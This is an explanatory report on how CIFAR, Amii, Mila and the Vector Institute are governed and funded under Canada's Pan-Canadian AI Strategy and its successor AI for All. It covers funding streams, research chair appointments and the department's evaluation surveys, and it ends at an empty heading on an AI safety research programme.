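# CIFAR, Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

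## The four organisations and what each one does

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a federal programme that has funded AI research and training since 2017 and the commercial use of the results since 2021. Four non-profit organisations carry out its research side. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, administers the money for researchers and runs the national programmes. Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, officially the National Artificial Intelligence Institutes, host those researchers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, or "the department"), the federal ministry that leads and oversees the strategy, provides the money.

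Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute each have their own board, and two of them are older than the strategy. They are not branches of CIFAR, although in the first phase the money went roughly from the department to CIFAR and then to the institutes.

### CIFAR

CIFAR, founded in 1982, is a registered charity, not a government agency. It gathers academics from different disciplines into programmes with five-year terms and pays for their meetings and some of their joint work, while they stay at their home universities. In an evaluation of its funding to CIFAR, ISED (2022) counted 600 members of these programmes between 2016–17 and 2020–21, at 211 universities and research centres in 25 countries. CIFAR is small compared with Canada's three federal granting councils, which pay for most academic research and had about a hundred times its budget.

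In 1983, soon after it was founded, CIFAR launched a programme called AI, Robotics & Society, one of the first AI research programmes in Canada. It later supported AI research through a programme on learning in machines and brains. The federal government has helped fund CIFAR since 1987, and provinces, foundations, companies and private donors supply much of the rest.

### The three institutes

Mila has the longest history, having grown out of a laboratory that Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal founded in 1993. Bengio was a pioneer of deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered artificial neural networks. Mila is still best known for deep learning, with particular strengths in language modelling, machine translation, object recognition and generative models. According to Mila, the laboratory expanded in 2017 into a collaboration between the Université de Montréal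 and McGill University, with Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal as close partners. It became a non-profit in 2018. It also hosts professors from Laval, Sherbrooke, Concordia and the École de technologie supérieure.

Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, began in 2002 as a machine learning centre set up by the Alberta government and the University of Alberta. Amii says it took its present name in 2017 and became an independent non-profit in downtown Edmonton. The provincial agency Alberta Innovates put nearly $2 million into that change and describes the new body as affiliated with the university. Amii's staff list includes University of Alberta people who handle finance, trust accounts and hiring. Edmonton's speciality is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The University of Alberta says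 in *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute* that it has one of the world's largest centres for reinforcement learning.

The Vector Institute, the newest of the four organisations, started in 2017 as an independent non-profit, with the University of Toronto as a founding partner and the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton among its co-founders. It focuses on deep learning and machine learning, and works a good deal with hospitals. Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026) lists Ontario's economic development ministry as the funder that helped "to establish the institute" and deliver its core programmes. Vector's mandate emphasises Ontario, but some of its researchers work outside the province. Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* reports 57 faculty members, most of them at Ontario universities and a few as far away as the University of British Columbia. They are university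 professors who also belong to Vector, which is what "hosting" a researcher generally means at all three institutes.

CIFAR's own account only partly fits these histories. Sandusky (2022), in *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, credits the strategy with having "established three new National AI Institutes". That is fair for Vector, leaving aside Ontario's part, but in 2017 Mila's laboratory was already 24 years old and Amii's centre was 15. Around that time, both gained a national title, federal money and a legal existence of their own.

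### Why Ottawa gave the strategy to CIFAR

In 2017 the government selected CIFAR to develop and lead the strategy. The reasons have to be inferred from CIFAR's position at the time. It had been running AI programmes for more than thirty years and receiving federal money for nearly as long, so the department knew how it worked. Canada's leading AI researchers already had ties to it: Bengio co-directed one of its programmes, Hinton had been a fellow and adviser, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, was an associate fellow. CIFAR also did not belong to any of the universities that stood to benefit, although its office is in Toronto, close to Vector's.

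CIFAR also suited the plan because it was used to organising researchers it did not employ. One person ISED interviewed argued that this gave it an advantage in new fields, where other funders had fewer experts to judge proposals. That is an insider's view, and the evaluators warned that many of their interviewees ran the programmes or benefited from them.

The strategy supported three centres to build on existing research capacity. Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton already had recognised concentrations of researchers in deep learning, machine learning and reinforcement learning. A single national laboratory would have had to persuade professors to move, or else start without them. The regional plan meant that CIFAR had to get three separate institutes, each backed by a province and several universities, to act together occasionally.

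The aims were mostly about people as well. The strategy was meant to attract top AI researchers to Canada, keep the ones already there and train their successors. The department also expected more productive research, more collaboration across the country and a better understanding of how AI would affect society. The long-term goal was for Canada to have "world leading research capacity". The institutes were meant to work with industry from the beginning, but getting Canadian businesses to adopt AI only became a pillar of the strategy in the second phase.

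### Who does what

The department funds the strategy through contribution agreements, which are contracts to pay an outside organisation for stated purposes, with conditions on spending and reporting. The recipient keeps its own board and staff. During the first phase, CIFAR had two such agreements, one for its older research programmes and one for the AI strategy. CIFAR then signed its own funding agreements with the institutes. The department was responsible for administering its agreements with CIFAR and monitoring CIFAR's plans and progress.

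| Body | Role in the strategy | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|
| The department | Funds and oversees the strategy; monitors and evaluates results | The federal government |
| CIFAR | Administers the research chairs, the national programmes and the work on AI and society | Its own board |
| Amii, Mila, Vector | Host researchers, train students, work with companies | Three separate boards |

The chairs in the middle row are the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, researchers affiliated with one of the institutes who receive renewable funding, normally for five years. They are the largest part of CIFAR's job. CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* also lists short-term Catalyst Grants for new collaborations, summer schools, meetings between scientists and policymakers, and "Solution Networks", which are teams that design and try out responsible uses of AI. The roles differ slightly in a newer research programme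 on AI safety, which the department leads and CIFAR administers.

The table also slightly oversimplifies the second phase. Since 2021 the department has had direct agreements with the institutes for commercial work, so an institute now deals with CIFAR about its researchers and with the department about its business programmes. Other bodies have also joined, including the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which provides computing capacity to researchers, and the Standards Council of Canada.

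### Who governs the institutes

The institutes' own documents can largely settle whether CIFAR controls them. The most detailed is the Vector Institute's *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2026), which sets out who may make commitments on behalf of the Toronto institute. Vector is a corporation with its own by-law, and its board must approve every purchase or sale of real estate, any pledge of the institute's assets and any unbudgeted liability above $100,000. The board's officers approve the hiring of top executives. The policy contains eighteen pages of approval thresholds, down to who may sign for a $3,000 purchase, and gives CIFAR no role in any of them. Its only provision concerning funders requires the board to make sure that the institute's procedures meet the terms of its funding agreements.

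Universities have the most influence at Mila. Mila's *Board of Directors* lists eleven people. Seven hold university positions, including the president of Polytechnique Montréal and the heads of research at McGill and the Université de Montréal; the chairman, Pierre Boivin, is McGill's chancellor as well as an investor. The other four come from companies, and no one represents CIFAR. CIFAR did not choose Mila's scientific director either. A committee selected by Mila's board and its scientific council appointed Hugo Larochelle, as BetaKit reported in *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*.

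Amii describes itself as an independent non-profit governed by a board of people from universities, industry and the public sector. One of Amii's lists of directors includes the University of Alberta's dean of science, and the two directors it announced in March came from energy and business (Amii, 2026).

Some individuals link CIFAR's board to those of the institutes. CIFAR's *Board of Directors* currently lists Scott Bonham, and the Vector Institute names a Scott Bonham among its former directors. CIFAR's immediate past chair, William Young, also chairs the insurer Intact Financial, whose chief executive sits on Mila's board. Such ties may well make it easier for the organisations to contact each other, but nothing suggests that any of these people sat on an institute's board on CIFAR's behalf.

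Canadian non-profits have members instead of shareholders, and the members normally elect the directors, so an organisation could hold power over an institute without sitting on its board. Nothing in Vector's policy, the board lists or the institutes' descriptions of themselves indicates that CIFAR holds such power. On this evidence, it has no board seat, vote or ownership at any of the three institutes.

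CIFAR's power over the institutes is limited to that of a funder. It approves the researchers whom the institutes nominate as chairs, and its funding agreements limit what the chair money can be spent on. It cannot dismiss an institute's chief executive, rewrite its budget or forbid it to take on a corporate sponsor. CIFAR's influence over an institute also depends on the institute's other sources of income. In 2024–25, during the second phase, about a quarter of Vector's revenue came from the federal stream that CIFAR administers. Ontario, corporate sponsors and the department's direct funding supplied most of the rest. Losing the CIFAR stream would hurt Vector badly, especially its research, but Vector would still have a board, a building and other income.

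CIFAR's position with the department is similar, and arguably weaker. Federal money made up about 55 percent of its revenue between 2016 and 2021, according to ISED's published figures. The years and organisations differ, but by those figures CIFAR depended more on the department than Vector now depends on CIFAR.

### From the first phase to AI for All

The strategy has had two phases. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* dates the first from 2017 to 2022, with $125 million from the 2017 federal budget, all of it given to CIFAR. The second runs from 2021 to 2031. The 2021 budget gave it $443.8 million, divided among several organisations for commercialisation, standards, and talent and research. CIFAR's share is for talent and research. The minister formally launched this phase in June 2022, and the government added money in its 2024 Fall Economic Statement. AI for All,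 a national AI strategy that followed in June 2026, extends well beyond research to privacy law, job training, data centres and public services.

For CIFAR and the institutes, AI for All appears to extend the existing arrangement rather than replace it. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which sets out AI for All, does not mention the Pan-Canadian strategy by name or announce the end of any of its programmes. In it, the government promises to strengthen the institutes, raise the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200 and put $130 million into the institutes' commercial programmes. CIFAR's second-phase funding already runs to 2030–31.

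The strategy's name may be changing faster than its substance. Amii now attributes its federal support to AI for All, but still presents itself on the same page as part of the Pan-Canadian strategy. The department has begun to write about the older strategy partly in the past tense.

CIFAR is less prominent in the new plan, AI for All, than it was in 2017, when it ran the whole strategy. AI for All mentions it once as a research organisation and otherwise only in the title of the chairs. The existing agreements can continue under the new plan, but about sixty more chairs will need funding. AI for All does not specify whether this will mean a larger agreement with CIFAR or a new one.

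## How federal money reaches the three institutes

CIFAR was the only channel for the strategy's federal money until 2021, when the department began paying the institutes directly for their work with companies. More recently, the department has started to fund individual institutes for specific projects, such as building a computing cluster. Much of the money the government has promised the institutes since June 2026 would also bypass CIFAR.

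### The first phase: everything through CIFAR

CIFAR received the $125 million under a single contribution agreement. Its funding agreements with the institutes specified, among other things, what chairholders could spend their money on, mainly students and salary supplements. The institutes had no contract with the department under the strategy, so any that wanted different terms would have had to ask CIFAR.

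In its 2022 evaluation, ISED found that CIFAR had passed 93 percent of the money to the institutes and kept 7 percent for administration, coordination and its AI & Society programme, which ran workshops and policy events on the effects of AI. That made CIFAR a fairly cheap intermediary, especially as some of the 7 percent paid for events rather than overhead. But the 93 percent was not all for research, because the funding agreements let chair money cover some administrative costs.

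The department intended $86.5 million of the $125 million, or 69 percent, for the chairs. Given the 93/7 split, each federal dollar breaks down into roughly 69 cents for chairs, 24 cents for the institutes' other work and 7 cents for CIFAR. These figures are rough because the chair amount was a plan for the whole phase, while the split describes money transferred by March 2021. If the same proportions held to the end, the institutes had about $30 million to share beyond the chairs. An equal division would give each one $2 million a year, a small amount for an organisation with staff and premises.

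The money also moved more slowly than the headline figure suggests. Spread evenly over five years, $125 million is $25 million a year, so CIFAR would have received about $100 million by March 2021. ISED's records show $66.1 million:

| CIFAR's financial year | Strategy money from the department |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $0.1 million |
| 2018 | $5.7 million |
| 2019 | $22.8 million |
| 2020 | $21.8 million |
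| 2021 (nine months) | $15.7 million |

The last row covers a shorter period because CIFAR changed its financial year. Allowing for that, CIFAR received about $22 million a year from 2019 onwards, not far below the even rate, so most of the shortfall dates from the first two years. This is roughly what one would expect, since CIFAR announced the first 29 chairs only in 2018 and the spending on a five-year chair continues long after the announcement. CIFAR probably needed the $58.9 million still to come in March 2021, because many of the chairs it had approved had years left to run.

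### The second phase: two routes

The 2021 budget changed both the amount of federal funding and how it reaches the institutes. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) lists five sets of recipients, each with one or more contribution agreements of its own. The table gives the funding periods as the department now describes them.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
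|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | $208 million | 2021–22 to 2030–31 | AI chairs, training and national programmes ($160 million); CIFAR's older research programmes ($48 million) |
| Global Innovation Clusters | $125 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Adoption of Canadian AI products by industry |
| Amii, Mila and Vector | $60 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Work with companies |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | $40 million | 2022–23 to 2026–27 | Computing capacity for AI researchers |
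| Standards Council of Canada | $8.6 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | AI standards |

The Global Innovation Clusters are five federally funded industry groups that support joint projects between companies. They received about twice as much as the three institutes received directly.

These amounts add up to $441.6 million, which is $2.2 million less than the announced $443.8 million. The same $2.2 million separates the two figures given for CIFAR's AI funding, $160 million and $162.2 million, both of which appear in ISED's 2022 evaluation. The items in the 2021 budget add up to $443.8 million if CIFAR's AI funding is counted as $162.2 million. The $160 million figure, added to the $48 million for CIFAR's older programmes, gives the $208 million that CIFAR receives. The government therefore seems to have set aside $162.2 million and agreed to pay CIFAR $160 million. ISED does not say where the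 difference went. The department may have kept it to cover the cost of running the programme, but that is a guess.

CIFAR's share of the $443.8 million runs for ten years. The other $233.6 million was for five years and, except for the computing money, ran out in March 2026, although the government calls the whole amount a ten-year sum.

CIFAR's $160 million is more than the budget for the whole first phase, but it has to last twice as long, so it averages $16 million a year, compared with the $25 million a year planned in 2017. In practice the change may have been small, because CIFAR had received only about $16.5 million a year up to March 2021 and still had first-phase money to come. ISED noted that the timelines for CIFAR's second-phase funding were amended several times and that money was deferred from one year to the next, while the institutes spent their direct funding on schedule.

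Each institute could receive up to $20 million in direct federal funding over five years, or about $4 million a year. This funding pays for courses, advice and projects that help companies use AI. At Amii, for example, students work on applying AI in a company.

### Conditions on the direct money

An institute could spend at most 15 percent of its direct funding on operations and maintenance, broadly the cost of running the organisation. By the time of ISED's second-phase evaluation, Amii had used 15 percent, Vector 14 percent and Mila 12 percent. The clusters had a limit of 10 percent, and three of the five had exceeded it, partly because they had set-up costs before project spending began.

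CIFAR's 7 percent was the share it kept before passing money on to the institutes, which then had their own running costs. Comparing it with this 15 percent therefore doesn't show that direct funding costs more to administer. Paying the institutes directly removes one layer of administration, but it also gives the department three more agreements to manage, with their meetings, risk assessments and expense claims.

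The department also wanted half of each institute's revenue to come from non-federal sources. Mila reached 53 percent and Vector 52 percent, but Amii reached only 47 percent. ISED nevertheless concluded that the organisations it funded had met or exceeded their matching requirements, which slightly overstates Amii's result. For every $100 of revenue, Amii would have needed about $6 more from outside the federal government to reach half.

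The department had set no such target for attracting outside money in the AI strategy's first phase, although many of the people it interviewed believed that federal support had persuaded provinces and companies to contribute.

Provincial grants, payments from companies and fees for services all count towards the non-federal half, so an institute with generous provincial funding can meet the target without attracting much business. The clusters, by contrast, had to match their federal money with money from industry. The target gets harder to meet as federal support grows. If an institute is exactly at 50 percent and receives another $5 million a year from the department, it has to find another $5 million a year elsewhere to stay there.

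### What the provinces pay

Two provincial governments made new commitments to their institutes in 2026. Quebec gave Mila $36 million in February to sustain its research (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*). Alberta committed $50 million to Amii in July, hoping that the institute's research will lead to shorter wait times, new jobs and intellectual property owned in Alberta (Kervin, 2026, *Alberta puts $50 million behind Amii's AI research*).

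Each of these sums is larger than the $20 million that the institute could receive directly from the department between 2021 and 2026. The comparison is not exact, because the federal money was for work with companies, while the provinces were mainly supporting research. Still, provincial funding this large makes it hard to see the institutes as simply federal bodies. Ontario also supplies part of Vector's revenue.

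Alberta's money could also solve Amii's problem with the 50 percent target, if the province pays it quickly enough to keep up with new federal grants. But any province can change its mind about funding. During the first phase, provincial support for CIFAR's older programmes fell steeply, in large part because a five-year provincial agreement was cancelled. Provinces also have their own reasons for paying. Alberta, for example, wants the resulting intellectual property to stay in the province, which is a narrower aim than the national strategy's.

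### After the first $60 million

The institutes' original direct funding of $60 million ended in March 2026. In the 2024 Fall Economic Statement, the government gave their commercial work another $24 million over three years, starting in 2025–26, according to ISED's description of the strategy. This money added to the original funding for one year, then replaced it from April 2026, and runs until March 2028. It averages $8 million a year for all three institutes combined, a third less than the $12 million a year they had before.

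The $130 million that the government promised in AI for All would more than make up for that. In the strategy, ISED describes it as money for commercialisation programmes "across the National AI Institutes", which means Amii, Mila and Vector together, but the government does not say there how they will divide the money or over how many years. The period matters because $130 million over five years would be $26 million a year, more than double the old rate, while over ten years it would be $13 million a year, barely above the old rate.

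Much of the earlier money helped existing companies learn to use AI. The new money is also meant to create companies, partly through "founders-in-residence", who build a start-up around a research idea while based at an institute. The government wants the institutes to work more with venture capital firms and to write guides for using AI in particular industries.

The Venture Scientist Fund is separate from this pledge and is not a way of distributing the $130 million. Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched the fund in January 2026 to invest in at least 55 start-ups. The government presents it in AI for All as a US$100 million venture, but in June *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) described US$100 million as the amount the fund was aiming to raise.

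### Jobs for single institutes

Vector has the firmest of the new federal commitments. ISED's published record lists a contribution of $19,728,023 from April 2025 to March 2029. That is about $4.9 million a year, more than the average Vector could receive annually from the original commercial funding. Vector is to add a computing cluster for AI research, which companies will also be able to use.

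The computing money comes from a newer federal programme for AI computing, separate from the $443.8 million and from the $40 million for the Digital Research Alliance, whose project ran late. The government has earmarked $200 million for the Alliance and the institutes to meet immediate needs, and the stated purpose of Vector's agreement closely matches that description. If Vector's money comes from that $200 million, its share is about a tenth.

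Amii's new work is mostly in training. In September 2025 it received $9 million from the federal government to teach AI skills to nearly 5,000 energy workers. A year later Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, launched the $13 million National AI Literacy Initiative in Edmonton. It will offer free courses to up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers, according to *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026). In June the government's target for teachers was just over 3,000, but that figure was for educators trained with classroom kits and may not be comparable.

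McLauchlan reported in September that the government had chosen Amii to run the programme. Amii was an obvious choice, since it already taught about 125,000 students a year. Some of the $13 million may go to partners, because Solomon had told reporters in June that all three institutes would help provide the training.

The government has made Mila responsible for open-source AI, meaning models that people can generally download, modify and use for free. Mila will work on this with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. AI for All contained a promise to support open-source AI but no budget for it, and as of mid-September Mila and the government had not agreed on a sum. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, confirmed that the institute was negotiating federal funding. Solomon said only that the amount was "in the tens of millions".

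These commitments are at very different stages:

| Federal money | Amount | For whom | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | $19.7 million, 2025–2029 | Vector | Signed agreement |
| Commercial work, from the 2024 Fall Economic Statement | $24 million over three years | All three institutes | Funded; split not published |
| Training for energy workers | $9 million | Amii | Announced as an investment in September 2025 |
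| AI literacy | $13 million | Programme led by Amii | Launched in September 2026 |
| Commercial programmes in AI for All | $130 million | All three institutes | Promised in June 2026, without a split or timetable |
| Open-source AI | "Tens of millions" | Mila | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

Only the first row shows a signed contract with an exact value and an end date. The others are not necessarily doubtful, and the literacy programme has already started, but the table's total would be a misleading guide to what the institutes can spend now. The two largest items, the $130 million and possibly Mila's open-source money, are the least settled.

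### What is left for CIFAR

CIFAR's $208 million is 47 percent of the original budget for the second phase, or 36 percent excluding the money for its older research programmes. Between 2021 and 2026, CIFAR still had the larger of the two funding streams serving the institutes, averaging $16 million a year compared with $12 million in direct funding. CIFAR's stream would no longer be the larger if the government paid out the $130 million over five years.

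CIFAR is no longer the only body that pays the institutes under the strategy, although money for the chairs still goes through it. It has not simply lost money to the institutes, because the direct federal funding pays for work that was never central to its role. In 2018 an institute that wanted more from the strategy had to deal with CIFAR. In 2026 Mila is negotiating with the government about open-source AI, and Vector has its own federal contract for computers. The government can now commission work from one institute without involving CIFAR or the other two. This is probably quicker, and it lets each institute do what it is good at, but CIFAR cannot balance one institute's gain against another's because it does not control most of the new money.

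The two funding streams are harder to separate in practice than in the accounts, because much of what the institutes offer companies is access to researchers whom CIFAR's chairs help keep in Canada. If the department expanded the commercial programmes but not the chairs, the institutes would have to serve more companies with the same researchers. The department is the only body that funds both.

CIFAR has come to rely more on the department, even as the institutes rely less on CIFAR. ISED found that about 30 percent of CIFAR's funding in the second phase came from non-federal sources. The federal share was therefore roughly 70 percent, up from about 55 percent between 2016 and 2021, a period that began before the strategy existed. The strategy's money does not cover everything CIFAR now does for it. CIFAR staff and others told the evaluators that international work on responsible AI had become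 essential, but that the second phase had not properly funded it, so CIFAR was paying for some of it out of its own budget.

The main advantage of funding through CIFAR is that it lasts longer. CIFAR's agreement runs to March 2031, three years after the institutes' current commercial funding ends, and a ten-year budget makes it easier to promise five-year chairs. People interviewed about the institutes and clusters wanted longer federal commitments and more freedom in how to spend the money.

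The planned increase in chairs could also restore some of CIFAR's importance. In June McLauchlan put the increase at roughly 70 new appointments, about half the current number of chairs. If CIFAR's AI budget had to grow in the same proportion, it would need around $8 million more a year, though the figure could be lower because its other programmes would not have to grow as fast.

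## How research chairs are appointed and joint programmes are run

Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute nominate candidates for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and CIFAR decides whether to approve them. CIFAR also runs most of the institutes' joint programmes, which are much smaller than the chairs programme.

### From nomination to renewal

An institute nominates a researcher for a chair, and once CIFAR approves the nomination, a five-year term begins (ISED, 2022). Richard Sutton's chair at the University of Alberta followed this process, with Amii as the nominating institute. He already held the chair when ISED published its 2022 evaluation, and CIFAR renewed it in May 2026. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that terms from that round last until 2031, when CIFAR's current federal funding ends.

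A chair adds research money and usually some extra pay to a university post. The university does not have to be near the institute. Eight of the 32 chairs that Amii gained or kept in May 2026 are outside Edmonton, at universities in Vancouver, Burnaby, Regina and Ottawa. The University of British Columbia has some chairs affiliated with Amii and others with Vector.

How CIFAR judges a nomination is less clear. Its programme page gives the aims as recruiting leading AI researchers to Canada and retaining those already there, but does not list selection criteria, a standard award or the reviewers. CIFAR has committees of scientific advisers for the strategy, but the page does not state whether they assess nominations. The share of nominees CIFAR rejects would be especially useful to know, because it would show whether CIFAR's approval is a real test or the institutes are in effect choosing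 the chairs themselves.

The first renewals of the second phase came in April 2023, when seven Vector researchers received another five years as chairs (Hemmadi, 2023, *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*). This timing fits with five-year terms starting from the first appointments in 2018. CIFAR now announces renewals alongside new chairs, but it does not explain on its programme page what a researcher must have achieved to be renewed.

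### What a chair is worth

In the May 2026 round, CIFAR had $24 million for 42 chairs, an average of about $570,000 each over five years, or $114,000 a year, though individual awards may differ a good deal. In the first phase, the planned $86.5 million for roughly 105 to 113 chairs averaged about $800,000 each. The average seems to have fallen, although the first-phase amount was a plan and some of those chairs continued into the second phase.

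This is a small amount for a federal research chair. A Canada Excellence Research Chair is worth $10 million over seven years, more than twelve times as much per year. The granting councils award these chairs to attract world-class researchers in areas of strategic importance to Canada.

The first-phase funding agreements let chairholders spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administrative costs, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED checked spending from January 2019 to March 2021 at one institute, which it did not name. Graduate students' salaries and training took 42 percent, which ISED saw as confirmation that much of the money supports students, but salary supplements for chairholders took nearly as much, at 40 percent. If the same proportions applied to the current average award, a chairholder would have about $48,000 a year for students and $46,000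 in extra pay. The other two institutes may have spent their money differently.

Extra pay is a reasonable use of money meant to keep people from leaving, but few chairs depend on it alone. In ISED's first survey, 43 of 51 also had grants from the federal granting councils, and some chairs also work for companies. CIFAR lists Sanja Fidler at Nvidia, Roger Grosse at Anthropic and Joelle Pineau at the Canadian AI company Cohere, though some entries may be out of date. ISED's interviewees thought that the freedom to hold such joint positions helped attract researchers. Jeff Clune of Vector, whose chair CIFAR renewed in May, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at US$4 billion. For someone in his position, the students and the network are probably worth more than the extra pay.

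### How many chairs there are

The number of chairs grew quickly in the first phase and slowly in the second:

| Date | Chairs |
|---|---|
| 2018 (first announcement) | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 43 |
| 2019–20 | 80 |
| March 2021 | 105 |
| 2021–22 | 113 |
| 2022–23 | 121 |
| 2023–24 | 129 |
| May 2026 | 143 |

By March 2021 CIFAR had 105 research chairs, exceeding its target of 85. It classed 55 of them as recruited and 50 as retained. The second-phase target was 135 chairs by March 2026, and the number of chairs rose by about eight a year until 2023–24.

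In May 2026, CIFAR announced 22 new chairs and 20 renewals, for a total of 143, the latest figure (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). Without the 22 new chairs, the total would have been 121, eight fewer than in 2023–24, even though CIFAR had made other appointments in the meantime, including two announced in October 2025 (CIFAR, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*). Unless CIFAR changed how it counts, more chairs ended than began between 2023–24 and the addition of those 22. The May announcement does not mention departures, which would be some of the best evidence on whether the programme keeps people in Canada.

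Amii received 20 of the 22 new chairs and Vector received two, while Mila had only renewals. Amii has been recruiting outside computer science, and its new chairs include a biologist, a cognitive scientist and Blair Attard-Frost, who works on AI policy. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, calls such researchers "bilingual" because they know both AI and another field.

### Money for the next chairs

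The $24 million was the last of CIFAR's second-phase AI budget. Anticipating this, CIFAR and the institutes had asked the government in July 2025 for another $186 million to extend the programme to 2036, warning that Canada would soon have no means of recruiting more AI researchers. The government did not immediately agree and instead started work on a broader strategy. Every existing chair had funding until at least March 2027, and Elissa Strome, who runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that there would be no gap if the new money came in time.

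In June 2026 the government promised in AI for All to increase the number of chairs to nearly 200. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) put the increase at about 70 positions, while University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* described a rise from 143, which would mean fewer than 57. The first figure implies a starting count of just under 130, so the two outlets probably started from different totals. At the average award of May 2026, 57 more chairs would cost about $33 million over five years and 70 would cost $40 million. The government also promised to let skilled AI workers into Canada faster and make it easier for them to become permanent residents, which could help with recruitment from abroad.

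The expansion has apparently begun. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) reported in October that CIFAR had created six new chairs, one of them for Portelance, a professor at the business school. Two others went to McGill. McGill's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* describes the programme as part of AI for All. CIFAR had committed all its earlier money by May, so new federal funding presumably pays for these six chairs. They would bring the total to 149 if nobody has left. McGill also says the linguist Timothy O'Donnell's chair was renewed, but he was already on the May list.

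### What the chairs told the department

For its evaluation of the second phase, ISED surveyed 120 chairs and received 72 replies. Sixty-one percent of respondents had considered a post abroad, with 40 percent looking only at foreign institutions and 21 percent at both foreign and Canadian ones. Forty-two percent said their research would not have taken place without CIFAR's money, and most of the others expected that its scope, quality or timing would have suffered.

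Among the chairs, 85 percent cited the flexibility to recruit researchers and students as a benefit, 79 percent cited contact with the institutes, and 77 percent cited contact with other chairs. About two-thirds said that CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research. These answers are more convincing than the ones about leaving, because the chairs were describing something that had happened to them.

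The 61 percent figure does not show how many researchers would have left Canada. Researchers can consider a job abroad without receiving an offer or accepting one, and academics with strong reputations often consider other jobs. The survey also covered only researchers who had accepted a chair. It left out those who turned one down, those who gave one up to move to California, and similar professors in Canada who never had one. If most of the professors who never had a chair also stayed, the chairs may have made little difference to where researchers live.

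Recipients also have an interest in describing the money as essential, particularly to the department that provides it. This can affect the results even when they answer honestly, because they cannot easily know what they would have done years ago without the grant and may give it too much credit.

About 44 of the 72 respondents (61 percent) had considered going abroad. Another 48 chairs did not reply, so the share among all 120 could be anywhere from 37 percent, if none of the 48 had considered it, to 77 percent, if all of them had. In the earlier survey the figure was 39 out of 52, or 75 percent. The apparent fall might mean that foreign jobs had become less tempting, but it might equally reflect who chose to answer.

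A better test would compare chairs with researchers whom the institutes nominated and CIFAR rejected, and follow both groups for several years. This test would be imperfect, since CIFAR presumably approves the stronger candidates, who get more offers from abroad, but it would at least compare what people did. ISED acknowledged in its evaluation that the strategy's effect is hard to isolate because there are many other federal AI programmes.

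### Meetings and training

CIFAR's joint programmes range from an annual conference to small research grants. They differ in how much the institutes have to do:

| Programme | Who runs and pays for it | Role of the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| AICan | CIFAR, under the strategy | Their researchers and students attend |
| Summer school | CIFAR and partners | Training in the institutes' main fields |
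| AI4Good Lab | CIFAR and partners | Amii has hosted an Edmonton edition |
| Catalyst Grants | CIFAR chooses and funds projects | The chair's institute administers the grant |
| National Research Council agreement | Five signatories; no budget announced | All three signed |

AICan is an annual symposium for researchers, students and people from other sectors. It drew 371 participants in 2019 and more than 600 in 2021, when it was online. CIFAR holds a separate annual meeting for the chairs. In the later survey, 52 percent of chairs named AI events as a benefit of the programme, well below the share who valued contact with the institutes or each other.

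The summer school teaches deep learning and reinforcement learning to graduate students. In 2020 it had 1,200 applicants from 75 countries for 300 places. The AI4Good Lab aims to interest undergraduate women in AI careers, and had about 30 participants in the programme that ISED described. At the end, 73 percent of participants were more interested in such a career than before. CIFAR could not give the evaluators contact details for most trainees, so they could not find out how many went into AI.

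CIFAR launched its first call for Solution Networks in September 2020 with the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian agency that funds research in poorer countries. The first team set out to test whether AI data platforms could improve economic opportunities for women farm workers in India.

### Catalyst Grants and the 2022 agreement

The Catalyst Grants have the strictest rules on working together. According to the University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants*, an undated notice of one competition, at least two researchers had to apply jointly, and one had to be a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. They had to come from different Canadian institutions, and they could not belong to the same AI institute or have published together. CIFAR expected to fund ten projects at up to $50,000 each a year for two years, or at most $1 million in total.

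The ban on previous joint papers means CIFAR probably funds new partnerships rather than ones that would have continued anyway. It also excludes some of the best existing teams, but those teams can more easily get ordinary grants. The second applicant did not have to belong to any of the three institutes, so a grant could link a Mila researcher with, say, a biologist at Guelph without involving Amii or Vector.

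Two recipients told ISED that their grants had led to new collaborations. One had worked with academics at the University of Waterloo with whom they would not otherwise have collaborated. The other had found four new partners, at McGill, British Columbia, Toronto and the California Institute of Technology, for a system that classifies gravitational-wave signals as they arrive. They also liked the quick approval and light paperwork. ISED chose its case studies in consultation with the organisations involved, so these may be among the more successful grants.

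The National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, has a looser agreement with CIFAR and the three institutes, a memorandum of understanding signed in May 2022. CIFAR (2022) described it as a framework for joint research projects, training and work with industry, but announced no budget, first project or deadline. The partners still have to find each project and its funding, though the framework can then save them time.

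### The AI safety research programme

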